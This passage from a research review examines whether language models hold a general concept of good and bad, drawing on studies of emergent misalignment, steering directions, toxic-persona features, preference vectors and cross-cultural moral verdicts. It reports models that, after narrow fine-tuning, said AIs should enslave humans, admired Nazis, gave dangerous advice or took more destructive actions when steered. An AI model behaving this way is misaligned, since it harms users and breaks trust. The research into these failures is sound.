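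However, a direction for pleasantness would be a poor guide to which actions are acceptable. Peiris reports that, in the same tests of Claude Mythos Preview, steering with positive emotions made the model take more destructive actions, while steering with negative emotions made it take fewer. An activity's appeal to the model was also only loosely related to pleasant feelings, and the tasks that models preferred were associated more consistently with intense emotions than with positive ones.

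Cho and colleagues tested whether pleasantness could explain the overlap they had found between models' moral ratings and their ratings of grammar or economic value. They had models rate how pleasant each item was, then correlated those ratings with the grammar or economic ratings. Across 30 combinations of model and item set, the correlation averaged 0.28, compared with 0.48 for moral ratings, and it was lower in 27 of the 30. Pleasantness may explain some of the overlap, but apparently not most of it. Kind acts tend to be pleasant to read about, so to separate pleasantness from morality, the researchers had to write unusual items, with pleasant details in the immoral scenarios and unpleasant ones in the moral scenarios.

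A model may also have many directions for valence. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) reports a direction, calculated from nine stories, that matched human valence judgements well in seven of 14 models. It did not appear in three older, smaller models. In a control with made-up words, it was no better than chance at classifying a standard set of film reviews, so the direction seems to depend on what words mean.

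Yet removing this direction from one model barely changed how well a newly trained probe could classify the reviews. The probe's score fell from 0.909 to 0.907, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Other parts of the activations evidently contained nearly the same information. If a model's output about a film stays the same after researchers remove a "good versus bad" direction, the model may be relying on another one.

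### Evidence about base models and causal use

Few studies have both examined base models and intervened on their activations.

| Study | Models | What the components or directions separate | Effect of intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schramowski and colleagues | BERT, trained further to compare sentences | Things one should and shouldn't do | Not tested |
| Reblitz-Richardson | Three base models | Moral and neutral subjects | Not tested |
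| Liga and colleagues | Seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions | Better and worse, by several standards | Changed verdicts |
| Yu and colleagues | Seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions | Different moral concerns | Changed questionnaire answers |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (post-trained) | Emotions | Changed preferences |
| Bianco and Shiller | One instruction-tuned model | Pain and pleasure | Changed choices |
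| Shi | Three instruction-tuned models | Rules and consequences; acceptable and unacceptable | Changed verdicts |
| Venkatesh | Three instruction-tuned models | Good and bad news | Changed the tone of replies |

The two studies that compared base models with their post-trained versions both suggest that post-training mostly adjusts what is already there. Liga and colleagues compared how the effect was divided among the attention heads in each base model and in its instruction-tuned version. On the new moral pairs, the correlation between the two versions was 0.88 to 0.96 for six of the seven models and 0.78 for the other. On the original moral pairs, the effects in the four smallest models were 13–48% weaker after instruction tuning. The study gave both versions plain text without the usual chat format, so the comparison covers how they complete sentences, not how an assistant would reply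 to a user.

Yu and colleagues found that the effects of instruction tuning depended on the developer. Tuning made the direction for care much clearer in Llama-3.1-8B but made all five concerns harder to separate in Qwen2.5-7B. It also made the Llama model easier to steer and the Qwen models harder to steer. An experiment on a single assistant could therefore overstate or understate what its base model had learned, depending on the developer.

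## Whether one distinction between good and bad governs behaviour across subjects

If a model has a general concept of bad, then dangerous code, reckless advice and cruelty should be linked inside it, and training it to produce one might lead it to produce the others. If it has separate habits for each subject, the bad behaviour should stay within the subject of the training. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues accidentally found evidence on this in the first experiments on emergent misalignment, when models trained to write insecure code began praising dictators and recommending crimes.

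### Training on insecure code

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for simple Python code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. In one example, the code should accept web addresses only from the user's company, but a missing backslash makes it accept lookalike addresses too. The researchers then asked the model neutral questions, such as what it thought about humans and AIs. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans, one of the researchers, quotes an answer in which the model said that AIs should enslave humans. In other answers, the model gave dangerous advice or expressed admiration for Nazis.

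Most answers were still normal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the original study found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48.

Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a stated reason, such as teaching a security course. The requested code was just as bad by a programmer's standards, but supplying it didn't betray anyone. This suggests that the misalignment came from harming an unsuspecting user, not from poor workmanship. The model trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests, so the misalignment was also more than a loss of restraint.

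Base models show the effect too. After fine-tuning on code, a base model tends to answer any question with more code, so the researchers put their questions inside a coding template. In this template, base models gave misaligned answers more often than post-trained models did. A model can therefore link insecure code with contempt for humans without post-training. Base models have no well-behaved assistant character to overcome, so their higher rate doesn't mean that they have a stronger concept of bad.

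The link doesn't seem to depend on stories about evil machines either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose pretraining data contained different mixtures of text about AI. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets, and no mixture gave consistent protection.

Other studies have found the effect less dependable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping the fine-tuning early usually avoided it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) argues that it may partly reflect surface properties of the training data, such as answer length. In Nadaf's experiments on a 14-billion-parameter model, insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time and the educational version 4.5–8.0%, reversing the original order. The conclusion that betraying the user matters more than the quality of the code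 therefore rests mainly on the GPT-4o results.

### Bad advice, wrong sums and unpopular tastes

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended the experiment to eight more subjects, including health, car maintenance and mathematics. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on any set of wrong answers, but not after training on the correct ones. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), describes a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user asked it for quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank.

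An assistant that gives a wrong answer to a sum when it could give the right one lets the user down, so the mathematics examples involve a moral failing as well as an error. They therefore do not clearly show that models connect moral badness with other kinds. Anders Woodruff's training data on unpopular tastes is a cleaner case. In one example, the assistant says it likes out-of-tune recorder solos, which harms nobody, yet training on such data also caused emergent misalignment. One explanation is that a model trained to express musical tastes most people would dislike also says things they would dislike on other subjects. That would fit the human-judgement hypothesis and Mowshowitz's suggestion that these models have learned to be "antinormative".

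Some of the misalignment may come from further training of any kind. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but both caused some, so the poor quality of the downvoted answers may explain only part of their effect.

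### The "toxic persona" feature

Wang and colleagues also searched GPT-4o's internal activations for what connected these subjects. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's activations for pretraining text, because they expected the important concepts to have formed during pretraining. They then measured how much each feature's activity rose after fine-tuning on wrong answers, and used steering to test 1,000 features with large increases. They identified ten that could make the original model misaligned when added and reduce misalignment in the fine-tuned models when subtracted.

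They called the most powerful one the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious speakers, such as two German airmen laughing about firing on a crowded market square. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character. The change in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the well-behaved ones. Subtracting it almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on wrong legal information.

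OpenAI suggests asking what sort of person would excel at the training task, and how that person would behave elsewhere. Suppose a model initially gives odds of 1 to 99 that the assistant in a document is malicious rather than helpful. A malicious assistant would hide a flaw in half of its programs, and a helpful one would leave a flaw by mistake in 2%. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds of malice by 0.5 ÷ 0.02 = 25, so the probability of malice rises from 1% to 20% after one example and to 86% after two. If the user asked for flawed code, either assistant would supply it, so the odds would barely change. Fine-tuning changes a model in small steps and does not calculate these odds, but the analogy explains why the educational version of the code had so little effect.

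On this account, a model connects bad code with cruelty because it has learned about a type of person who does many things that people condemn. It could learn about such people without having a single scale of goodness on which both score low.

The other nine features are also evidence against a single scale. Several of them respond to sarcasm or satire. Adding the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't increase its factual errors, whereas adding a satire feature did increase them. Models fine-tuned on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and those fine-tuned on wrong advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found similar variety across 8 models and 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different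 ways.

There are also signs that fine-tuning mostly brings out something the model already has. Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in o3-mini, a reasoning model, by rewarding it for wrong answers, although a reward conveys much less information than thousands of written examples. The model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". In the model trained on insecure code, 120 examples of secure code were enough to remove the misaligned answers. So few examples are unlikely to have taught the model a new concept of good.

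### A direction shared by different models

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues found a single direction with a similar effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model. They fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice, then computed the direction by subtracting its average activations for acceptable answers from those for misaligned ones. When they added this direction to the original model's activations, up to 50% of its answers were misaligned.

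They also ablated the direction, v, in fine-tuned models. With v scaled to length 1, the activations h become

h − (h · v)v

In a model trained on bad medical advice, doing this at each layer with that layer's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 11.25% to 0%. A direction from the medical model also reduced misaligned answers from 20.2% to 4.5% in a model trained to give reckless advice about extreme sports. The researchers had fine-tuned the medical model by adding small sets of weights in 9 places and the sports model by adding larger sets in 336, so the direction evidently did not depend on the details of either method. One would expect this kind of result if models have a central distinction between good and evil, as Yudkowsky inferred from the first experiment.

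Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components in a smaller Qwen model. They trained three versions, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and ranked each version's attention heads by how much they contributed to its misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for every version. Replacing the outputs of a version's top five heads with those of the original model reduced misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% for the medical version, from 50.7% to 12.5% for the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% for the sports one. Replacing random heads had much less effect, but the test used only nine questions.

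A model's ability to behave badly may be partly separate from its knowledge of what is bad. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found that deleting a tiny share of a model's weights, chosen using one type of harm, also reduced harmful answers of other types. The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks. In most cases, deleting weights linked to emergent misalignment in one subject also reduced it when the researchers later fine-tuned the model on another. But the weights behind harmful answers were separable from the rest mainly in post-trained models, rather than in base models. Post-training may therefore have helped to create the shared mechanism found in assistants.

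### Why being bad in general can be easier to learn

A model that gave bad medical advice and otherwise behaved well would also fit the training data. Evans points out that nothing in the data discourages bad behaviour on other subjects, because all the examples are bad. This explains why fine-tuning allows general misalignment, but not why a model would learn it instead of the narrow behaviour.

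In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the two outcomes directly. They first had to produce a model that was bad only at medicine, which was difficult. When they mixed in good advice on other subjects, either the misalignment still spread or the model hardly learned to give bad medical advice. They succeeded by minimising

loss on bad medical advice + λ × (KL divergence from the original model on other subjects)

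where λ sets how heavily to penalise changes outside medicine. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

The generally misaligned model achieved a lower loss on the medical examples than the narrow model, with a smaller change to its weights. Its loss also rose more slowly when the researchers added noise to that change. When they continued training the narrow model without the penalty, it became generally misaligned.

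One possible reason is that the narrow model has to identify which questions are medical, and its loss is high when it misclassifies one. Suppose that a generally bad model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9, for a loss of −ln 0.9, or 0.11 nats. A narrow model does the same for 19 questions in 20, but misclassifies a question about jaw pain as dental and gives the bad answer a probability of only 0.1, for a loss of 2.30 nats. Its average loss is 0.95 × 0.11 + 0.05 × 2.30 = 0.22 nats, twice that of the generally bad model. However, the narrow model could avoid most of this extra loss by treating every doubtful question as medical, without also giving bad answers on clearly unrelated subjects, such as praising dictators.

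The explanation also assumes that "be bad" is a simple rule for the model to follow. If the model had not learned to connect bad medicine, sexism and violence during pretraining, behaving badly in general would be more complicated than behaving badly in one subject. The study reports that the general direction influenced the model's predictions for pretraining text more than the narrow one did, which suggests that the connection already existed. Experts failed to predict emergent misalignment in a survey designed in advance, so none of this was obvious beforehand.

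Nadaf studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same answers after a description of the speaker as either dangerously reckless or carefully cautious, and Nadaf recorded how its activations differed. In four subjects, including code, the differences lay largely in the same few directions. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. When Nadaf added them to the original model, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

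Removing the directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the model may have lost the ability to represent a bad character. Because the original model had already been trained as an assistant, the experiment does not show that these directions came from pretraining.

### The case that misalignment follows similarity

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread of misalignment depends on how closely a question resembles the training data. They tested this in 12 combinations of six post-trained models and four harmful datasets. Before the harmful fine-tuning, they averaged the model's activations for the training questions to get a central point, c. They then measured the distance from c to each of 822 other questions as

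distance = 1 − cos(h, c)

where h is the activations for the question. After fine-tuning, a judge model scored the answer to each question for "evilness" from 0 to 100.

In all 12 combinations, questions further from the training data received less evil answers. The average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that evilness fell with every increase in distance. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07, so the closer questions had not already been easier to answer badly. But the researchers calculated the −0.73 from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, at whichever layer gave the strongest correlation, so predictions about individual questions would be less accurate.

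The format of the training data also had a large effect on misalignment. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as Python functions that returned the same advice, and rewrote insecure code as advice. For the same content, misalignment was 52.5% lower on average when the training data was in code format. A model that had simply learned to be bad should have been less sensitive to format.

They then tested whether models trained on different data share a misalignment direction. The table shows the average cosine between the directions from different versions of the same model.

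| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

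Versions trained on advice or conversation had similar directions, but these had little in common with the directions from insecure code. Li and colleagues also removed the insecure-code direction from the Olmo version trained on bad medical advice. Its misalignment rose from 4.48% to 15.28%, though it should have fallen if both directions represented general badness. Removing the medical version's own direction instead reduced misalignment to 1.30%.

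Li and colleagues also reject the idea that fine-tuning gives a model an evil persona. When they told four models to be evil, the correlation between distance and evilness ranged from −0.66 to 0.69. When the same models were instead trained on insecure code, the correlation was strongly negative in every case. This is good evidence that the training doesn't switch a model to an evil character on every question, but it doesn't rule out a character that becomes active more readily when a question resembles the training data.

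Similarity explains where misalignment appears better than it explains what form it takes. Similarity might lead a model trained on bad medical advice to give reckless answers to other requests for advice, but it is less clear why similarity alone would make the model say that AIs should rule over humans.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four models on harmless examples where selecting by sex is appropriate, such as breeding farm animals. The models then applied the habit to people. The share of misaligned answers to questions about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, but no more than 2% of answers to the standard questions for emergent misalignment were misaligned. The habit spread to similar questions without making the models malicious in general. General malice seems to require something specific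 to bad examples.

### How both results could hold

A model could have a general representation of bad conduct that determines how it misbehaves, but activate it mainly for questions that resemble its training data. Evans reports results that fit this account. Models trained on insecure code were more misaligned when a question appeared inside a coding template. When the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only after a trigger phrase, its answers to unrelated questions were also misaligned only when the phrase was present.

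The low cosines are inconclusive too. Subtracting one average from another picks up every difference between the two sets of answers, including whether they contain code. Directions that look unrelated can also lead to similar behaviour. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found two directions in the same model that both caused misalignment, although their cosine was only 0.04. The changes these directions produced in later layers were more alike, with a cosine of 0.42.

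Removing the insecure-code direction more than tripled the medical version's misalignment, which is harder to explain. Removing a mixture of badness and code should have reduced misalignment, or at worst made little difference. The shared attention heads that Haseeb and Tahir found don't resolve this, because all three of their versions were trained on advice. Nadaf's directions did include code, but they came from descriptions of a speaker, not from models trained to write insecure code.

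Researchers could settle more of this by varying content and format separately. They would train copies of one model on bad medical advice and on insecure code, with each kind of content written both as advice and as code. For each harmful copy, they would train a harmless copy on good answers in the same format. All the copies would then read the same set of answers, and subtracting each harmless copy's activations from those of its harmful counterpart would cancel most of the effect of format. If models have a general concept of bad, taking the direction that remains for any one harmful copy and removing it from the others should reduce their misalignment too. If Li and colleagues are right, this should work only between datasets that were close together in the original model. Repeating the experiment on base models would help show whether any shared concept came from pretraining.

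### A preference vector

Researchers can also look for a general distinction between good and bad by studying what a model chooses. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave two post-trained models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, pairs of tasks and had them pick one from each pair to complete. The 6,000 tasks included mathematics problems, stories and harmful requests. The researchers used each model's choices to score every task, with higher scores for tasks the model tended to pick.

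They then trained a probe to predict these scores from the model's activations, x, as it finished reading a task:

predicted score = w · x + b

The list of weights, w, is the preference vector, and b is a constant. On tasks not used in training, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic, such as mathematics, out of training and tested the probe on it, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87. The probe also gave higher scores to true statements than to false ones, although it was trained only on choices between tasks. The vector therefore applies to many subjects, including some where "good" has nothing to do with morality.

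Steering showed that the vector affects Gemma's choices. The researchers added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Gemma's chance of choosing a given task ranged from about 1% when they favoured the other task to about 99% when they favoured that one. A random direction had no effect. The same method produced no comparable change in Qwen, so the evidence there is only that the vector predicts choices.

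### Whose "good" the vector represents

Gilg and colleagues next had the models play other characters, including Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. When Gemma was acting as its usual assistant, responses to harmful requests scored 4.52 points lower on the vector, on average, than responses to harmless requests on the same topics. When it was playing Kross, they scored 1.15 points higher. A probe on a separate model that only encodes text did not show this reversal, so the wording of the conversation probably doesn't explain it. In Qwen, the gap shrank but did not reverse.

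The vector also carried some information about Kross's other preferences. His preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, so a probe that had learned only what the assistant likes should have predicted them badly. The actual probe's predictions had a weak positive correlation of 0.24 with his preferences. Steering with the assistant's vector also changed which tasks Gemma chose when playing each of six characters. In open-ended conversation, adding the vector could make Kross more evil but did not make the assistant measurably more evil.

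In Gemma, then, the vector seems to represent what is good according to the character the model is playing. A representation of goodness itself, or a fixed representation of what most people approve of, should not reverse when a user asks for a villain. The model could still have either representation elsewhere, and it needs some way to recognise what people condemn in order to play a character who seeks it out. Emergent misalignment could leave that ability intact and change only which character's preferences guide the answers.

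The evidence on models fine-tuned to have a bad character is mixed. In Llama-3.1-8B, a vector from the ordinary assistant partly predicted the preferences of a version trained to hide malice in helpful-sounding advice. But Gilg and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen to be a sadist, partly on bad medical and financial advice. The assistant's vector correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's vector correlated at 0.05 with the assistant's. At least in that model, fine-tuning seems to have created a partly new set of preferences instead of reversing the old ones.

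These experiments did not include base models. If base models have a similar vector, it should follow the standards of the implied speaker, as in the earlier example of strict and lenient writers. The same act would then score well in a torturer's memoir and badly in his victim's.

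## How verdicts change with the language, country and period of the training text

If a model copies the judgements in its training text, its verdicts should change with the language, country and period of that text. A model trained on Polish newspapers from the 1880s should judge divorce roughly as their writers did. If models arrive at the same concept of good and bad whatever text they are trained on, their verdicts should converge. The human-judgement hypothesis also allows verdicts to agree on some questions and differ on others, since every community might care about harm and broken promises but disagree about divorce.

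Because English dominates most training text, a model's verdicts can converge across languages even when the opinions of the people writing in them differ. Suppose that 80% of people writing in English approve of moving an ailing parent into a care home, and 30% of people writing in Hindi do. With plenty of text in both languages, a model would learn to predict 0.80 in English and 0.30 in Hindi. With too little Hindi text to learn the difference, it might pool the two. If 95% of the relevant text is English, it would then predict 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.775 in both languages. The answers would agree only because the model had applied English speakers' opinion to everyone. With the proportions reversed, they would also agree, at 0.325.

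Different verdicts in different languages don't always show that a model has learned what each community thinks. A model that understands Hindi poorly will give different verdicts in Hindi even if it has learned nothing about what Hindi speakers think. So researchers have to compare a model's answers with the opinions of people in each community, as well as with its answers in other languages.

### Moral directions in five languages

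Schramowski and colleagues had found a "moral direction" in English sentence embeddings. In an early test from 2023, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues looked for the same direction in English, Arabic, Czech, German and Mandarin Chinese (*Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*). They machine-translated the original verbs and questions, then computed a direction for each language in XLM-R, a model pretrained on many languages, and in five models that each specialised in one language. The table shows how well the resulting scores correlated with people's ratings of the same actions.

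| Language | Multilingual model | Single-language model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Arabic | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Czech | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| German | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Chinese | 0.86 | 0.80 |

These correlations provide little evidence about whether the models had learned local opinions. The ratings came from the earlier study's international participants, with no separate data from Arabic or Czech speakers. The phrases were also not designed to reveal cultural differences, and included actions such as killing and thanking, on which people in most places have similar views.

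The single-language models provide better evidence of convergence. Their scores correlated with one another at 0.86 to 0.92, although they had learned from different collections of text. But most of the models gave nearly meaningless scores until Hämmerl and colleagues trained them further to compare sentences, using an English dataset and its translations into the other four languages. The Chinese model was an exception, since its scores already correlated at 0.70 with people's ratings. The extra training may have made the models more alike.

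The multilingual model also showed signs of English influence. Its German and English scores correlated at 0.95, compared with 0.89 for the separate German and English models. Developers had trained another version of XLM-R to give a sentence and its translation similar embeddings, and its scores in different languages matched one another more closely than any model's scores matched people's. Hämmerl and colleagues concluded that this training had more or less removed any cultural differences.

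In a comparison of translated film subtitles, many of the largest differences between languages turned out to be the multilingual model's mistakes. The model gave the German phrase "Pures Gift" a positive score of 0.65, probably because "Gift", German for "poison", looks like the English word "gift". It gave the German for "I'll strangle you!" a score of 0.90, and scored any Czech sentence containing the word for "crowbar" as very good. A researcher who saw only the scores might have mistaken these errors for cultural differences.

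Hämmerl and colleagues also gave the models a standard moral questionnaire, after rewording questions whose negative vocabulary had skewed the models' answers. None of the models reproduced the average pattern of answers from the Czech Republic, Germany, the United States or China. However, the human samples were mostly educated and left-leaning, and in the three Western countries answers varied more within each country than between the national averages. Even a perfect model of each country's writers might therefore not have matched these averages.

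### Comparisons with world surveys

Researchers can avoid some translation problems by asking a model in English about people in a particular country. This tests the model's knowledge of those people's verdicts, not its own verdict. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) did this for 20 models. It used data on 19 moral topics in 55 countries from the World Values Survey, and on eight topics in 39 countries from a 2013 Pew Research Center survey.

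For each country and topic, they compared how probable a model found an approving and a disapproving statement, such as that divorce in a given country is "always justifiable" or "never justifiable". The score was

Δ = log p(approving statement) − log p(disapproving statement)

They averaged Δ over five pairs of moral terms and rescaled the result to run from −1 to +1. The table shows how some of the models' scores correlated with the survey answers.

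| Model | World Values Survey | Pew |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01 | −0.26 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | −0.41 | 0.03 |
| Qwen, 72 billion parameters | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | −0.33 | −0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 Instruct, 70 billion parameters | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Gemma, 9 billion parameters | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Many of the older or smaller models had correlations near or below zero. Several newer ones did much better, but Llama 3.3 did not, despite being large and fairly recent. The researchers could not obtain token probabilities from OpenAI's chat models, so they asked those models for a number from −1 to +1 instead. Some of GPT-4o's advantage may come from this more natural question. Most of the high correlations came from post-trained models, so they are weak evidence about what pretraining teaches.

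A model can achieve a high correlation on this test without capturing any cultural differences. Suppose people in one country rate divorce at 0.4 and stealing at −0.8, while people in another rate them at 0 and −0.9. A model that ignores the country and always gives divorce 0.2 and stealing −0.85 has a correlation of 0.96 with the four survey figures, because people in both countries condemn stealing more than divorce. To test whether a model captures cultural differences, researchers have to look at how its scores for one topic vary from country to country.

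In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, much of the same team (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) found that the average variance between countries was 0.075 in the World Values Survey but only 0.004 to 0.021 in the models' scores. This means that a typical country differed from the average by about 0.27 (the square root of the variance) in the survey and by 0.06 to 0.14 in the models' scores. Homosexuality was one of the most divisive topics, with a variance of 0.209 in the survey but 0.002 in the scores of one model, BLOOM. When the researchers asked whether two countries had similar views on a topic, each model was right only about half the time.

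These models were small and already old when the study came out, with at most 774 million parameters. The survey and probability scales also measure different things, so a difference in spread is hard to interpret on its own. A more serious failure, and one that does not depend on the scale, is that none of the models could reliably identify which topics divide countries most.

Larger models also make cultures look too alike, at least when they interpret stories. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, collected people's statements of the morals of stories in 14 combinations of language and culture, then had models including GPT-4o and Gemini write their own. People who compared the two sets preferred the models' versions, which were close in meaning to the human ones. But the morals the models wrote varied much less between languages and relied on a narrower set of widely shared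 values. A model that had learned typical human opinion better than its variety would produce this pattern. Because these models are assistants, post-training could be responsible, as it was for the narrowing of answers in the polling experiment by Grief-Albert and colleagues.

The values that models settle on also differ from the average opinion of any country. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave leading models 116 short moral scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. Most models gave more weight than the Americans did to care and fairness, and less to authority, loyalty and sanctity. Within each company's range, the larger and more capable models were further from the American average. This is some evidence against the idea that a better model is just a better copy of public opinion. But people who write a lot online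 and people who rate answers during post-training may differ from the public in the same direction. Someone who thinks care and fairness matter most could also read the result as progress towards goodness, and the comparison cannot show which explanation is right.

### Thirteen models in six languages

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) is the most thorough comparison of languages. It tested 13 open models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The questions came from four sets. Two, including ETHICS, had labels from English speakers, and one had labels from Chinese speakers. The researchers machine-translated these three into the other languages. The fourth, UniMoral, needed no translation because people had judged its dilemmas separately in each of the six languages.

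The researchers measured agreement with these labels using the weighted F1 score, which combines, for each verdict, how often the model is right when it gives that verdict and the share of cases with that label that it finds. A perfect score is 1. As expected, the models did best in English on questions with English labels. On the Chinese set, they did best in Russian, with a score of only 0.51, and slightly better in English than in Chinese. The UniMoral results are the most informative because each language had its own labels.

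| Language of questions and labels | Score on UniMoral |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

We would not expect such a large gap if the models had learned each community's standards equally well from its own text. They may instead apply English speakers' standards in every language, which would produce more errors where local opinion is further from English speakers'.

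But the Hindi score of 0.32 seems too low for that. If a question has two answers and each is correct half the time, random guessing scores about 0.5, and always giving the same answer scores about 0.33. A person who applied American standards to Indian dilemmas would probably do better than that, since workers in India agreed with the American labels on 94% of the short everyday items in ETHICS. UniMoral's dilemmas are harder, but the score looks more like a failure to understand or complete the task in Hindi than a foreign moral outlook.

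The quality of the labels may also differ between languages. If Hindi-speaking annotators disagreed with one another more than English-speaking ones did, their majority verdict would be harder for anyone to predict. To allow for this, researchers could measure how well one Hindi speaker predicts the majority verdict of the others. They could also translate each dilemma into English and collect English speakers' verdicts on it. If a model's Hindi answers matched the English speakers' verdicts better than the Hindi speakers' verdicts, that would be good evidence that it was applying English speakers' opinions to Hindi dilemmas.

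### Reasons that converge more than verdicts

Farid and colleagues asked whether the models reasoned differently in different languages. They had a second model rate how much the explanations written by Qwen3.5-27B, the model with the best average score, relied on each of ten ethical theories. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences for everyone's welfare, was the most prominent theory in five of the languages, with 38–56% of the total weight. Deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules, was the most prominent in Hindi, with 38%. Appeals to God's commands never had more than 3% of the weight, even in Arabic. The explanations went through similar stages in every language, such as identifying the problem and applying a principle.

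This looks like a shared way of reasoning that produces different verdicts, which would support the human-judgement hypothesis. But the evidence comes from one model's explanations, which post-training may have taught it to write in a standard form. A model that has learned to list the people affected and weigh the consequences could do so in any language, regardless of what produced its verdict. An expert who checked the second model's ratings found good agreement, but checked only 40 explanations, half in English and half in Hindi.

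The researchers found little sign that the verdicts reflected local values. They tested whether words associated with particular moral concerns made a verdict of "permissible" more likely, using nearly 265,000 decisions on translated questions. Words associated with care did so in four of the six languages. The overall pattern was the same in English, Russian and Chinese, although their speakers report different values in surveys. In UniMoral, the people who judged each dilemma had also completed moral questionnaires. How much they valued care did not significantly predict the models' choices in any language, and in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi none of their moral values did.

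The language of a question does affect other parts of an answer. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) asked five open models for advice on subjects such as health and business, using the same 20 questions in six languages and mentioning no culture. The advice was consistently worse in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than in English. Even after the answers were translated into English, another model could match most of them to the culture associated with the original language. The models evidently use local knowledge when they answer in a local language. But an answer can refer to the right schools and foods without weighing a daughter's duty to her parents as people there would.

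### What the training text can reveal

If a model copies judgements, it should sometimes be possible to find the originals in its training data. Farid and colleagues searched the public training data of OLMo-2-32B for passages that appear word for word in the model's answers to moral questions. In more than 26,000 English answers, about 3.1% of tokens belonged to such matches, and the figure was similarly low in the other languages. The overlap was almost the same for correct and incorrect answers. Most matches were in the middle of the explanations rather than in the final decisions.

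This low overlap is good evidence that the model was not reciting long passages about the dilemmas. It also makes it unlikely that the model got answers right by reproducing more of its training text. But the imitation hypothesis at issue here does not require recitation. Suppose the training data contains the sentence "It was cruel of him to mock her stammer", and the model writes that laughing at a girl's speech impediment is unkind. The two sentences share almost no words, but a model that had learned from the first could produce the second using synonyms and an association between ridicule and blame.

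The search could also miss a memorised verdict. "Wrong" is a single word that appears millions of times in the data, so no search for matching text can show where a particular use of it came from. A model might have memorised the usual answer to a famous dilemma and then explained it in new words. The 3.1% that does match doesn't show what influenced the model either. Common phrases such as "it is important to consider" appear in a huge number of documents, and Farid and colleagues accept that a match does not prove that a document caused the judgement.

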